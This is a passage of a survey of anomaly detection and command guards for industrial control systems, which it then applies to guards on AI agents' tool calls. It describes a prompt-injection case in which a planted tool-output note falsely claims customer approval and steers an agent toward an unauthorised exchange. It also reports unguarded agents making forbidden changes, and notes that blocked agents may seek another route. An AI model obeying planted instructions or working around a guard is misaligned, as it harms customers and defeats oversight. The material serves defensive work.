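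The monitor must also calculate how fast a command would make the level change, because before the inlet opens, the level is steady and the time remaining is unlimited. Carcano's rules include valve and pump settings already stored in the PLCs, but the method doesn't use a new command to predict the next state. Urbina and colleagues mention research by Mitra and colleagues that takes look-ahead further by calculating all the states a system can reach. The model is safe if no input can take the system out of the safe set. The calculation requires simplifications and a good knowledge of the system.

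### Replacing an unsafe command

A monitor that predicts an overflow still needs a rule for handling the command. *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* (McLaughlin, 2013) introduced C2, a system that intercepts commands from operators and controllers before they reach the machinery and checks each one against a policy on how staff and controllers may use the devices. C2 is meant to limit even authorised senders, because an intruder who takes over one computer or account can often do anything with the equipment.

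Refusing a command can be dangerous. Suppose pressure is building in a vessel and an operator orders a relief valve to open fully, but the policy allows no more than 80%. If the guard refuses the command, the valve stays shut. Opening it to 80% would respect the policy and still release the pressure. C2 is designed to avoid causing unsafe behaviour when it denies what McLaughlin calls "slightly erroneous yet legitimate operations". Urbina and colleagues describe C2 as modifying the control signal to keep the plant out of an unsafe state. In tests on six representative control systems, policy checks added less than 3.5% overhead and C2 introduced no new unsafe behaviour.

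Writing the policy is the hard part because safe use of a device depends on its mechanical limits and on what nearby devices are doing. Engineers must also work out a safe response to each refusal. According to Urbina and colleagues, C2 is better suited to plants where logical rules define safety than to plants where engineers would first have to model continuous change. They also correct McLaughlin's list of what C2 must trust, which includes process engineers and sensors but omits actuators. C2 must trust the actuators too, because approving a "close" command achieves nothing if the valve doesn't close.

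C2 resembles a traditional safety interlock, a mechanism that prevents a machine from running in dangerous conditions. Urbina and colleagues see no difference between how C2 handles accidents and how it handles attacks. This is an advantage for AI agents, since a well-meaning agent that deletes the wrong database can do as much damage as a hijacked one.

A guard that intercepts commands should also report what it did. Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre discuss a filter by Sicard and colleagues that sits between a PLC and its actuators and silently blocks commands when the plant is too close to a critical state. The control server can't tell whether a command was blocked or a valve is broken. An AI agent whose call is blocked without explanation might repeat it or look for another way to do the same thing.

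### Invariants from design documents and from data

Writing rules by hand takes a lot of work. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) started with rules that engineers derive from a plant's design. For example, if a tank's level is low, its inlet valve should be open. The pump should be on if that tank's level is high, the level in a tank further along is low, and the valve between them is open. A monitor reads all the sensors and actuators at each time step and raises an alarm if any rule fails. System operators helped the researchers derive 22 rules for WADI, a small water distribution network built for research, and SWaT already had 38.

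Feng and colleagues then extracted rules automatically from recordings of normal operation:

1. Turn each moment of the recording into a set of true statements. Some describe actuators, such as "pump 2 is off". Others describe sensors, using the values at which an actuator usually switches, or the typical sizes of a reading's change from one second to the next.
2. Find combinations of statements that occur together often enough that coincidence is an unlikely explanation.
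3. Keep a rule "if X, then Y" only if Y was true every time X was. If σ is the share of time steps at which a set of statements held, this means σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1.
4. Try the rules on further normal data, and choose the settings that give the most rules without exceeding a chosen false-alarm rate or taking too long to check.

WADI has 67 sensors and 36 actuators. With 12 days of data for step 3 and two more for step 4, the method produced 3,259 rules at the stricter of two false-alarm limits. Many were rules an engineer would be unlikely to write. One was that if a certain pump is off, two others are off too, and it exposed an attack on two of WADI's pumps that none of the 22 design rules covered. At SWaT, about 65% of the rules connected non-adjacent stages of the plant. Data can also correct a rule for sensor noise. An engineer's rule that a valve is off when the level is below 60 caused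 false alarms, but the corresponding rule from the data, with a limit of about 59.04, caused none.

However, these rules describe what was always true in the recording, not necessarily what must be true for the plant to be safe. If a backup pump never ran during those 12 days, its first use could break hundreds of rules at once. Feng and colleagues warn that recording only part of a plant's normal operation can lead to many false alarms. The recording must also be free of attacks, or the attacker's actions will count as normal. A broken rule also doesn't show how serious the problem is, whereas an engineer who lists a burst pipe as a critical state has already judged it to be serious.

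In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to recordings of attacks to find new combinations that might do damage at SWaT. In one, the inlet valve of the raw water tank opens while the tank's outlet valve is closed and several other devices are in particular positions. When the researchers tried it on the testbed for seven minutes, the water rose continuously and could have overflowed. The same "open valve" command is routine when the outlet is open. But at least three of the other patterns they selected for testing described how the plant was already running, so a guard that blocked every such pattern without human review would have interfered with normal operation.

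Even a correct invariant can miss harm that depends on time. Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre describe a mixing tank that receives one ingredient and then another, and releases the product through a valve at the bottom. Opening the valve during filling breaks an invariant, but an attacker can wait until the tank is empty and then stop the valve from closing without breaking one, because an empty tank with an open valve is normal for a short time at the end of each batch. Their detector therefore learns how long the process usually takes to move from one important value to the next. *SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, instead refines the invariants to account for the PLC's current state, which affects how the PLC interprets sensor data and issues commands.

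### When the order of commands matters

Some attacks use only permitted commands and end in a permitted state, but pass through a forbidden one on the way. Suppose a pipe can draw from two sources that must never mix, so valves A and B must never be open together. Valve A is open, and an operator wants to switch to B.

| Step | Close A first | Open B first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A open, B closed | A open, B closed |
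| After one command | Both closed | **Both open** |
| After both commands | A closed, B open | A closed, B open |

A message-shape check would pass all four commands in the table, and a check of the final state would pass both orders. A state check that predicts the effect of each command before it runs would block "open B" while A is open.

A sequence check is meant to catch the same mistake from the trace. *Modeling Message Sequences for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Caselli, Zambon and colleagues, 2015) models the traffic as a Markov chain. The researchers group messages with the same meaning, then count how often a message from one group follows a message from another. If "open B" follows "close A" in 98 of 100 cases, that transition has a probability of 0.98. The model also stores the average time between the two messages and how much it varies. A detector could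 raise an alarm at a transition that is new, rare or badly timed. Caselli and colleagues built such models from one to five days of traffic at a water treatment plant and two gas companies, but left the detector to later work.

The state check and the sequence check can disagree. If valve A jams open after receiving a "close" command, the commands are still in the right order, but opening B next will leave both valves open. Only a state check with a working position sensor on A would prevent this. Conversely, an operator might safely close A, handle an unrelated problem and then open B, but a sequence model could flag this as unusual.

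In Carcano's steam pipe example, closing the outlet and opening the inlet cause the same build-up of pressure in either order, so it is a poor example of an attack on message order, though Caselli and colleagues present it as one. Their example of loading a new program onto a PLC depends more clearly on order. The normal procedure is to lock the controller, stop and delete the old program, transfer and create the new one, start it, and unlock the controller. In the laboratory, a valid "start" message crashed some PLCs if a program was still running. In another of their scenarios, every valve position is acceptable, but an attacker opens and closes the main valves of a water pipeline so quickly that the pressure waves break the pipes.

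A state model can cover many of these cases if it stores a little history. If it records whether a program is running, "never start a program while one is running" becomes an ordinary state rule. If it records when each valve last moved, a rule can forbid rapid switching. But the engineer has to know which history matters. A Markov chain can learn a regular order without anyone explaining it, but it is sensitive to its training data. Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre explain that too little data makes small, harmless variations look suspicious, while too much can produce a model that includes nearly every transition.

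*Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems* (Koucham et al., 2016) combines the order of events with the state of the process. Its method extracts *temporal rules*, which are conditions on how states and events may follow one another, from recordings of sensors and actuators. For the two valves, one rule might be "after A opens, B stays closed until A has closed". The method turns each rule into a small monitor that reads new events and reports violations. Because the rules refer to the valves themselves and not just to messages, an operator can more easily see what went wrong or why an alarm was false.

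Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre note that one attack can violate so many rules that the attack becomes hard to analyse. A follow-up, *Efficient Mining of Temporal Safety Properties for Intrusion Detection*, concentrates on removing redundant rules. The monitors also have to store part of the trace, and storing less saves resources but may cause them to miss attacks.

The right order can also depend on what the control software is doing. *SCAPHY* distinguishes the start-up of supervisory software from its normal operation. Creating a connection to a device is routine during start-up but suspicious later. Industroyer, the malware that shut down a Ukrainian power station in 2016, created such connections when the software was already controlling the process.

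### Combining state rules with residual tests

Residual tests and forbidden-state checks miss different things. The table applies both to the 1,000-litre tank, assuming that the forbidden-state check uses the reported level and predicts the effect of each command.

| Event | Residual test | Forbidden-state check |
|---|---|---|
| The inlet jams shut and the level stays at 400 litres | Alarm, because the model predicted a rise | No alarm, because 400 litres is acceptable |
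| An operator opens the inlet for five minutes at 900 litres | No alarm, because the level rises as predicted | Blocks the command |
| The sensor sticks at 400 litres while the tank fills | Alarm, because the reading should be rising | No alarm, because the reported level is acceptable |
| An attacker lowers the reported level very slowly | No alarm if the error stays within the test's limits | No alarm until the reported level nears capacity, possibly after an overflow |

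Rules that connect several devices may help with the slow attack. Feng and colleagues argue that a falsified reading will eventually contradict some other part of the plant. For example, a pump that switches at a fixed level might be on when, according to the reported level, it should be off. This is plausible if the attacker controls only one sensor, but less so if the attacker can also falsify the pump's status.

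Residual tests require either equations for the process or enough recorded data to fit a model, plus someone to choose the alarm threshold. Critical-state rules require engineers to identify what each register controls and which combinations are dangerous. Engineers must also supply rates of change and response times if the monitor predicts future states, and a safe substitute for each command it replaces. Deriving rules from data avoids most of this manual specification, but engineers still have to provide a clean recording of all normal plant operation, including rare procedures such as maintenance, and decide which of several thousand rules should trigger an alarm.

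## Detection and false alarms on real plants

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on only one or two plants, often the SWaT testbed. The operator of another plant needs to know whether a detector would catch attacks there, and how often it would raise an alarm over ordinary work such as maintenance. Recent comparisons suggest that a detection rate measured on one plant poorly predicts the rate on another, and that a legitimate change in operation can look much like an attack.

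### The same disturbances on a simulator and a plant

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) ran 11 detectors on data from two continuous processes: the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 53 channels of readings and commands, and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels. Blakely took recordings of both in normal operation and added the same artificial disturbances, such as a slowly drifting sensor or small setpoint changes that imitate an operator.

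Blakely scaled each disturbance to the range of the channel it altered, because a change of ten degrees might be large for one sensor and small for another. The main results use the second of four severity levels. At this level, values often stray far from normal but stay within the channel's permitted range, so a simple high or low alarm does not go off.

Each detector could flag at most 0.1% of normal samples. At one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, that limit allows about three false alarms a day. A 1% limit would allow about 29.

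Blakely ran seven disturbances on both processes. For six of them, the table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged, first on the simulator and then on the plant. The classical family includes principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how readings usually vary together. Dependency detectors learn which readings are statistically linked, and causal detectors try to learn which readings influence which others.

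| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Imitation of an operator's changes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
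| Added noise and lost precision | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |

Detection rates fell on the plant, but very unevenly. The best classical detector dropped on only one of the seven disturbances. It also scored 1.00 on two more that Blakely could run only on the plant, because the simulator lacks the equipment they target. The neural detectors never exceeded 0.12 on the plant, but Blakely set most of their parameters once, without tuning, so they might do better if someone tuned them to the facility.

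The table omits the most worrying disturbance for security, a replay of earlier readings. Stuxnet used replay, and every family scored zero against it on both processes, presumably because replayed readings are real readings from normal operation.

The classical results also look better than an operator could expect from any one detector, because the table shows only the best of four for each disturbance, chosen after the fact. Change-point detection reacts to how quickly readings change. On the plant, it did no better than chance when a disturbance added a constant to a sensor's readings, since this leaves the differences between successive readings the same. It did worse than chance when a disturbance froze sensors at a fixed value, because a frozen sensor varies less than a healthy one, but PCA separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly.

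Blakely's experiment can't show that simulation itself caused the drop, because the two processes differ in many other ways. A second real plant might have differed from the sodium loop just as much.

### What carries over

The detectors' ranking carried over better than their detection rates. Blakely ranked them on each process and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.54 at the 0.1% false-alarm limit, and about 22% of the pairs of detectors swapped order. The correlation was positive at every limit, but its statistical significance depended on how Blakely pooled the results. An operator may therefore be able to use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but not to predict how many attacks the chosen one will catch.

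In an earlier benchmark, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Blakely, Hartung and colleagues (2026) compared 30 methods on the same simulator and two real pilot plants. Average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed with the metric and the process.

The results may disagree because Hartung and colleagues used each plant's own faults, so the faults changed along with the plant. In Blakely's data, changing the disturbance on the same process altered the detectors' ranking more than changing the process did. The median tau between two disturbances was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with about 0.60 between the processes for the same disturbance. If that pattern holds more widely, operators should worry at least as much about which attacks a test included as about where it took place.

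Blakely assumed the figure of three false alarms a day. The thresholds came from the detectors' scores on normal samples, and the test period fell within the training period. But an operator has to set a threshold in advance and keep using it as the plant changes. Shi and colleagues' results on SWaT show how many more false alarms a fixed threshold can raise once normal behaviour shifts.

### Moving detectors between testbeds

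One obstacle to reusing a detector is that plants use different communication protocols. IPAL, the software that builds snapshots from network traffic, also translates each protocol into a common format. In his dissertation, *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, Wolsing (2026) used IPAL to run published detectors on data from four sites, retraining them on each site's normal operation. The sites were SWaT, WADI, HAI (a partly simulated power-generation testbed) and BATADAL (a simulated city water network with only one reading an hour).

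The table gives the percentage of attacks each method detected, followed by its number of false alarms. Seq2SeqNN uses neural networks to predict the next readings. TABOR learns the usual order and duration of a sensor's rises and falls, and how they relate to pumps and valves. PASAD is the method from Aoudi, and the invariant method is the one from Feng and colleagues. Wolsing helped develop the last two, SIMPLE and GeCo.

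| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2SeqNN | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
| TABOR | 56%, 27 | 57%, 3 | 46%, 4 | 14%, 2 |
| PASAD | 44%, 14 | 36%, 3 | 16%, 51 | 79%, 32 |
| Invariant method | 86%, 185 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 14 | 100%, 865 |
| SIMPLE | 75%, 18 | 64%, 8 | 88%, 4 | 71%, 4 |
| GeCo | 86%, 4 | 79%, 0 | 90%, 8 | 100%, 0 |

Some of these results make the detectors look better than they are. The invariant method detected every attack on BATADAL because it raised alarms almost constantly. TABOR had only four false alarms on HAI, but they covered large parts of the recording.

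The detectors ran on every site, so the protocols were no longer the problem. Wolsing traces some of the failures to the data. Many detectors rely on the process repeating, but HAI is noisier than the water testbeds and its turbine has no obvious cycle. BATADAL's readings are hourly, so values jump widely between samples and patterns are harder to learn.

Detection performance also depended on the detector's settings. On SWaT, TABOR's F1 score ranged from 0.07 to 0.79 across different settings, with a median of 0.15. Published scores usually come from settings that the researchers have tuned, but an operator at a new plant has no recorded attacks to tune against. The publications that Wolsing surveyed used an average of 1.3 datasets each, which gives little evidence of how well a detector would work at another plant.

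Wolsing also took detectors that learn the timing or order of messages and tested them in new settings. A Markov-chain detector caught every packet of a flooding attack on a power grid, but it caught none when an intruder changed the values inside Modbus messages, because the order of the messages stayed the same. A detector based on the average time between messages caught 98% of those altered packets. A detector's sophistication can matter less than which traces the attack leaves.

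### Why simple rules did so well

SIMPLE consists of four rules, each of which looks at one sensor or actuator at a time:

- *MinMax* raises an alarm if a value leaves the range seen in training.
- *Gradient* does so if a value changes unusually fast.
- *Steadytime* checks whether a value stays constant for an unusually long or short time.
- *Histogram* checks how often each value occurs within a fixed period.

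To allow for noise, every rule extends the learned range by half its width in both directions:

lower limit = min − (max − min) / 2

upper limit = max + (max − min) / 2

Together, these rules found 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Twelve detectors from the literature, all more complex, found 25 on average, although the best two found 32. Wolsing argues that many of the attacks are easy to see, because a reading jumps, freezes or goes far outside its normal range. Attacks this obvious can still be realistic. In an incident at a Florida water plant, someone set the sodium hydroxide concentration to about 100 times its usual level.

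An attacker who knows the alarm limits can stay inside them. Blakely's second severity level was designed to keep values within a permitted range, and a plain limit alarm caught none of those disturbances. SIMPLE's results show that the benefit of complex detectors is still unproven on these datasets, but they don't show that simple rules are enough.

Before the SWaT test, the researchers removed seven of the 51 sensors and actuators, whose normal behaviour no longer matched the training data. Other researchers have done the same, but an operator can't know in advance which ones will change.

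GeCo looks at how readings depend on one another. For each reading, it tries many equations that predict the next value from the current one and up to three other signals, and keeps the equation with the smallest error. It then applies a CUSUM test to the residuals. For the first water tank at SWaT, a version limited to two other signals produced this equation:

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

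This is very close to the tank equation an engineer would derive from the design. The program worked it out from recorded data, without anyone specifying which flow meters belonged to the tank.

Wolsing also compared GeCo with rules written by experts. Of 63 published rules for SWaT, he discarded 16 because they raised too many false alarms and 14 because they were duplicates. The remaining 33 found 53% of the attacks with three false alarms, while GeCo found 86% with four. The 16 rules discarded for false alarms show that even experts who know a plant can write rules that its normal operation breaks.

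GeCo's search becomes slow as plants get larger. On WADI, which has 122 signals, it tested about 74 million combinations and took almost 47 days on a machine with 128 processor threads. Many real plants have far more signals, so engineers would probably have to specify which ones could be related. GeCo's alarm settings also differed between sites, and Wolsing gives no way to find the best ones without attack data, though performance was fairly stable over a wide range of settings.

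### Maintenance on a power grid

Power grids are a harder test because operators regularly change how the system is connected. *Sherlock* (Wagner, Bader and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset created with software that simulates a grid and emulates its communication network. The data don't come from a real grid, but they include routine work that many datasets leave out, such as disconnecting a line for maintenance and rerouting the power.

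Five detectors ran for 12 hours on the smallest of three grids, which has 12 distribution substations. The test compressed a week's pattern of supply and demand into that time. Some attacks cut off communication or opened circuit breakers. Others falsified readings, and the most elaborate reduced a generator's output while sending the control centre readings that continued the earlier trend.

On the full data, PASAD and the invariant method raised one continuous alarm for most of the test, and the other three performed only moderately well. The researchers then removed the measurements that had changed substantially between training and testing, mainly because of maintenance and switching. These are the results after that heavy filtering:

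| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms | False alarms from benign events | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 0 of 18 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Invariant method | 0 of 18 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Seq2SeqNN | 7 of 18 | 10 | 0 | 150 seconds |
| SIMPLE | 16 of 18 | 33 | 33 | 81 seconds |
| GeCo | 15 of 18 | 94 | 30 | 76 seconds |

(The paper's overview of the dataset lists 17 attacks for this grid, so the totals may be off by one.)

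PASAD and the invariant method scored zero because an attack counted as detected only if an alarm started during it. This rule is sensible, since an operator learns nothing new from an alarm that is already sounding. If the researchers had instead measured the share of attack time during which an alarm was sounding, both methods could have scored very well.

All 33 of SIMPLE's false alarms came from benign events. The test contained only ten such events, so a single piece of routine work could set off several alarms, even though Wagner and colleagues had already removed the measurements that such work affected most. They acknowledge that no real operator could filter data this way, because any measurement might eventually change. SIMPLE's score of 16 out of 18 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a working grid.

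### Legitimate change that the model never saw

All these detectors learn what is normal from a recording, and any recording leaves out some of what a plant may legitimately do. Suppose the level in the 1,000-litre tank stayed between 400 and 800 litres throughout training. MinMax would set its limits at 200 and 1,000 litres. It would then raise a false alarm when staff empty the tank for its yearly cleaning, but no alarm if an attacker holds the level at 990 litres, just short of overflowing. Wider limits would prevent the false alarm but let an attacker change the level further without being detected.

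A longer recording helps, but Wagner and colleagues expect that even a long one would miss some valid configurations. A grid's normal state depends on the weather, the season, repairs and new equipment such as wind turbines.

Some of these changes don't invalidate an equation. The tank equation holds at 100 litres, even if the level never fell that low in training, because water is still conserved. This may be why GeCo held up so much better than the other detectors in Shi and colleagues' later SWaT data. But the equation fails if staff empty the tank through a drain that has no flow meter. Opening a breaker on a power grid causes a similar problem. It sends power along other lines and changes how the readings relate to one another, so the numbers GeCo fitted to the old layout are wrong even though the laws of physics still hold.

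Blakely's recording is a weak test of this problem, because 96.4% of its 2,796 labelled segments were steady operation and none were start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely thinks the neural detectors might outperform the classical ones at a plant that often changes operating modes, since they can learn more complicated patterns. They would still need training examples from those modes.

A more direct remedy is to give the detector information about upcoming changes, such as maintenance schedules, as Wagner and colleagues suggest. If a line is scheduled to be out of service from nine until noon, the monitor could switch to a model of the grid without that line, or at least attach the work order to the alarm so that the operator can check it quickly.

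### Combining detectors

Since detectors miss different attacks, running several together should help. Wolsing combined nine, counting SIMPLE's four rules separately. On SWaT, at least one of them caught 33 of the 36 attacks, while no single detector caught more than 31. The difficulty was deciding how many had to agree before the system raised an alarm:

| Rule for raising an alarm on SWaT | Attacks found | False alarms |
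|---|---|---|
| Any detector | 33 | 152 |
| At least two | 31 | 43 |
| At least four | 27 | 31 |
| A majority | 17 | 14 |
| All nine | 4 | 0 |
| GeCo alone | 31 | 4 |

None of these voting rules was clearly better than GeCo alone. Wolsing then weighted each detector's vote and searched for the best weights. On HAI, the weighted vote found 46 attacks with no false alarms, compared with GeCo's 45 attacks and eight false alarms. On SWaT, it only matched GeCo's counts until he also cleaned up some detectors' alarms, for example by ignoring very short ones. It then found 32 attacks with two false alarms.

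But those weights came from the same attacks that he used to measure the result, and a real plant has no such list. As a fairer test, Wolsing found weights on one testbed and used them on another. With weights from SWaT, the combined detectors found 12 of WADI's 14 attacks with one false alarm, while GeCo alone found 11 with none. With weights from WADI, they found 31 attacks on SWaT, the same as GeCo, but with six false alarms instead of four. An operator could therefore count on only a small gain, at least when one of the detectors is already as good as GeCo.

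Voting works best when detectors make different mistakes. It can remove a false alarm caused by a flaw in one method, but maintenance changes the readings that all of them use. On the Sherlock grid, SIMPLE and GeCo work very differently, yet benign events caused 33 false alarms in one and 30 in the other. If both learned from a recording in which a line was never out of service, their agreement that something is unusual is weak evidence of an attack.

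## Building a state check for an AI agent's tool calls

Most plant detectors learn what is normal from a recording, so they raise alarms over legitimate work that isn't in the recording. A guard on an AI agent's tool calls can often do without a recording. If a shop lets customers cancel only pending orders, the guard can look up an order's status in the shop's database and compare it with that rule. The lookup has no sensor noise, so it needs no alarm threshold. The hard part is predicting what each tool will do to the database, because its effects can't be worked out from the laws of physics.

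### Projecting the next state

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the general procedure. The guard holds a state s, which contains the facts that the policy depends on. A transition function Δ takes a state and a tool call and returns the state that the call would produce. The policy is a function Π that takes a state and returns "allow" or "block". When the agent proposes a call a, the guard follows these steps:

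1. Hold the call before the tool runs.
2. Project the next state: s' = Δ(s, a).
3. Test the projected state: Π(s').
4. If the result is "allow", run the tool and commit the change, so that s' replaces s.
5. If the result is "block", discard s', keep s, and tell the agent why, so that it can try something else.

In the project folder, s could record that a draft has two copies, and the policy could require at least one copy of every draft. If the agent asks to delete one, the count in s' is one, and the guard allows the call. If the agent then asks to delete the other, the count in s' is zero, and the guard blocks it. Neither call mentions how many copies exist. (The same procedure can be extended to facts that the guard knows only with some probability, such as whether a file contains personal data.)

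Many guards test a condition on the current state instead of computing s'. For the 1,000-litre tank, Δ adds 50 litres a minute and Π allows at most 1,000 litres, so opening the valve for t minutes is safe if:

level + 50t ≤ 1,000

The level must be at most 750 litres before the valve opens for five minutes. This rule is about the current state, but an engineer had to know what the valve does to write it. The same is true of a shop's rule that an agent may exchange only delivered orders.

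### Physical laws and declared effects

Each part of this procedure has a counterpart in a plant detector:

| Plant detector | State check on tool calls |
|---|---|
| State estimate x̂ₖ | State s, from the guard's own record or a fresh query |
| Command uₖ | Proposed tool call a |
| Predicted state Ax̂ₖ + Buₖ | Projected state Δ(s, a) |
| Critical-state rules | Policy Π |
| Next sensor reading yₖ₊₁ | Tool result, or a query after the call |
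| Residual | Any difference between that result and s' |

The five steps leave out the residual. Step 4 commits s' whatever the tool returns, so if a deletion fails because the file is locked, the guard's record will show one copy too few. To prevent this, the guard can query the storage system again before the next call, or change its record only on evidence that the action happened. The guard in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) takes the second approach. It marks a step as done only when it has a receipt, such as a tool call that produced a file stamped with the current work order number.

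The larger difference is that physical laws constrain Δ in a plant, while no comparable laws constrain it in software. Water is conserved even in a tank that nobody has modelled, which is why GeCo could recover a close copy of the tank equation from recordings. A delete tool, however, might move a file to a trash folder, erase it, or erase its backups as well. Its effect can also change. When Railway made deleted volumes recoverable after the PocketOS incident, any Δ written for the old command became wrong, even for an identical call.

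Someone therefore has to declare what each tool does, or learn it by comparing the data before and after trial calls. Watching a live call can correct the guard's record, but too late to prevent damage from that call. Neither approach works for a tool that runs shell commands, because a shell command can run any program on the computer and no fixed list can describe its effects.

Software state is often easier to check than a water level. An order is either pending or not, and the guard can usually read its status from the same database that the tool will change. The check also has no tolerance within which an attacker could hide a small error.

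### LeanGuard's evidence and rules

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that combines most of these pieces. The guard is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

When the agent proposes a call, an adapter written for the application takes a snapshot of the relevant data from the backend (the databases and services behind the tools). Each snapshot has a revision, a code computed from the data the decision depends on, so that an approval given for one state does not carry over to another. The check does not count anything the agent writes, or any text inside a tool's output, as evidence, so a document containing the words "the customer has already approved this" has no effect on the decision.

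LeanGuard then applies three kinds of rule:

- A *permit* places a call in a class of authorised actions. LeanGuard denies any call without one.
- A *requirement* adds a condition, such as "the order belongs to this customer".
- A *forbid* blocks a call outright, whatever else is true.

Considering only the rules that apply to a call, the decision is:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no check ended in an error)

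The last condition covers missing evidence. Suppose a rule requires that an order has not shipped, but the order's status is missing from the database. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call. A carelessly written program might instead treat "has shipped" as false and count the rule as satisfied.

Some rules also depend on what happened earlier. LeanGuard keeps a log of events and offers three operators for referring to it. The examples here are illustrative:

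| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | The condition held at the preceding relevant event | The last event on this order was a status lookup |
| ONCE | A matching event happened at some earlier time | The customer has proved their identity |
| SINCE | A condition has held continuously since an earlier event | The customer has not withdrawn consent since giving it |

A rule can limit an operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or resource, so looking up one order doesn't satisfy a rule that requires the agent to look up another.

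LeanGuard also writes a *dispatch reservation* to the log before an approved tool runs, then records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. This prevents a common kind of double payment. Suppose an agent issues a refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The shop may or may not have paid, so an agent that tries again could pay twice. Because the reservation is still in the log, LeanGuard denies a second attempt at any operation that the policy allows only once.

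### A valid exchange that fails

Sankar and colleagues illustrate the guard with a retail exchange. A customer wants to swap an item for one with a different price. The agent reads a tool output in which an attacker has planted a note. In it, the attacker lists a gift card for the price difference and falsely claims that the customer has approved. The agent proposes an exchange with that card. The call uses a real tool and has the right format, so it runs if there is no guard.

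LeanGuard finds that the order belongs to the customer, but two requirements fail:

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer owns the order | Backend snapshot | Passes |
| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | No confirmation in the log | Fails |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | Backend snapshot | Fails |

The same call would satisfy the payment requirement if the gift card were on the account, so checking the message alone cannot show whether the requirement is met. LeanGuard returns the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. The customer then confirms the exchange on a screen that the agent does not control. The agent proposes the exchange again with a payment method from the account, and LeanGuard runs it once and records it.

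Each confirmation works once, and only for the action with the arguments and details the customer saw. If the agent changes the replacement item after the customer agrees, it needs a new confirmation.

Sankar and colleagues also defined the meaning of the rules separately, in temporal logic, and proved that whenever LeanGuard's decision procedure returns "allow", the call satisfies the rules under that definition. Lean checks the proof when engineers build the policy, so nothing has to be proved while the agent works.

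The theorem excludes bugs in how LeanGuard evaluates its rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. A language model drafted them from the written policy, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. If the model and the reviewers both missed a rule, the proof would still hold. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the backend's state accurately and that every consequential call goes through the guard. McLaughlin's C2 relied on its engineers, sensors and actuators in much the same way.

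### Results in simulated customer service

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. The policies for the three businesses totaled 45 rules covering 43 tools. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no guard, a guard that only reported that a call had not run, and a guard that also explained which rule the call had broken.

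| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran and changed data | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success, all businesses | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Task success, shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Task success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Task success, phone company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Denied actions that the agent later completed properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

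The zeros follow from the design, because the same rules determine which calls run and which count as forbidden. Almost all of the unguarded agents' 33 forbidden calls broke a rule about the current state, such as cancelling a flight that had already left, or about earlier events, such as cancelling a booking before looking it up. The count of 33 is a minimum, because the researchers couldn't tell from the recordings whether customers had consented. Across the two guarded arrangements, LeanGuard stopped 338 changes that lacked the customer's confirmation, so the unguarded agents probably made many more than 33 unauthorised changes.

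A comparison with two other guards tests more directly whether state matters. With Progent, whose rules cover tool names and arguments, 2.6% of runs had a forbidden change, compared with 2.0% without a guard, a difference that could easily be chance. ToolSafe, which uses a language model to judge each call, reduced the share only to 1.6%. Most of the calls that both guards missed broke rules about state or earlier events. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it counts violations of LeanGuard's own rules, but it shows that a guard can inspect every call and still miss most violations of this kind.

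The effect on task completion is less clear. Completion fell by 1.8 percentage points overall with feedback, which could be chance (p = 0.21), and by 3.8 points under bare denial, which probably isn't (p = 0.007). In the shop, the loss was about eight points, which gains elsewhere partly offset in the average. One of the models showed a similar loss when the researchers ran it four times on the benchmark's official test tasks. A shop rule that allows only one modification per order may be partly responsible. It is stricter than the benchmark's written policy and stopped 158 calls.

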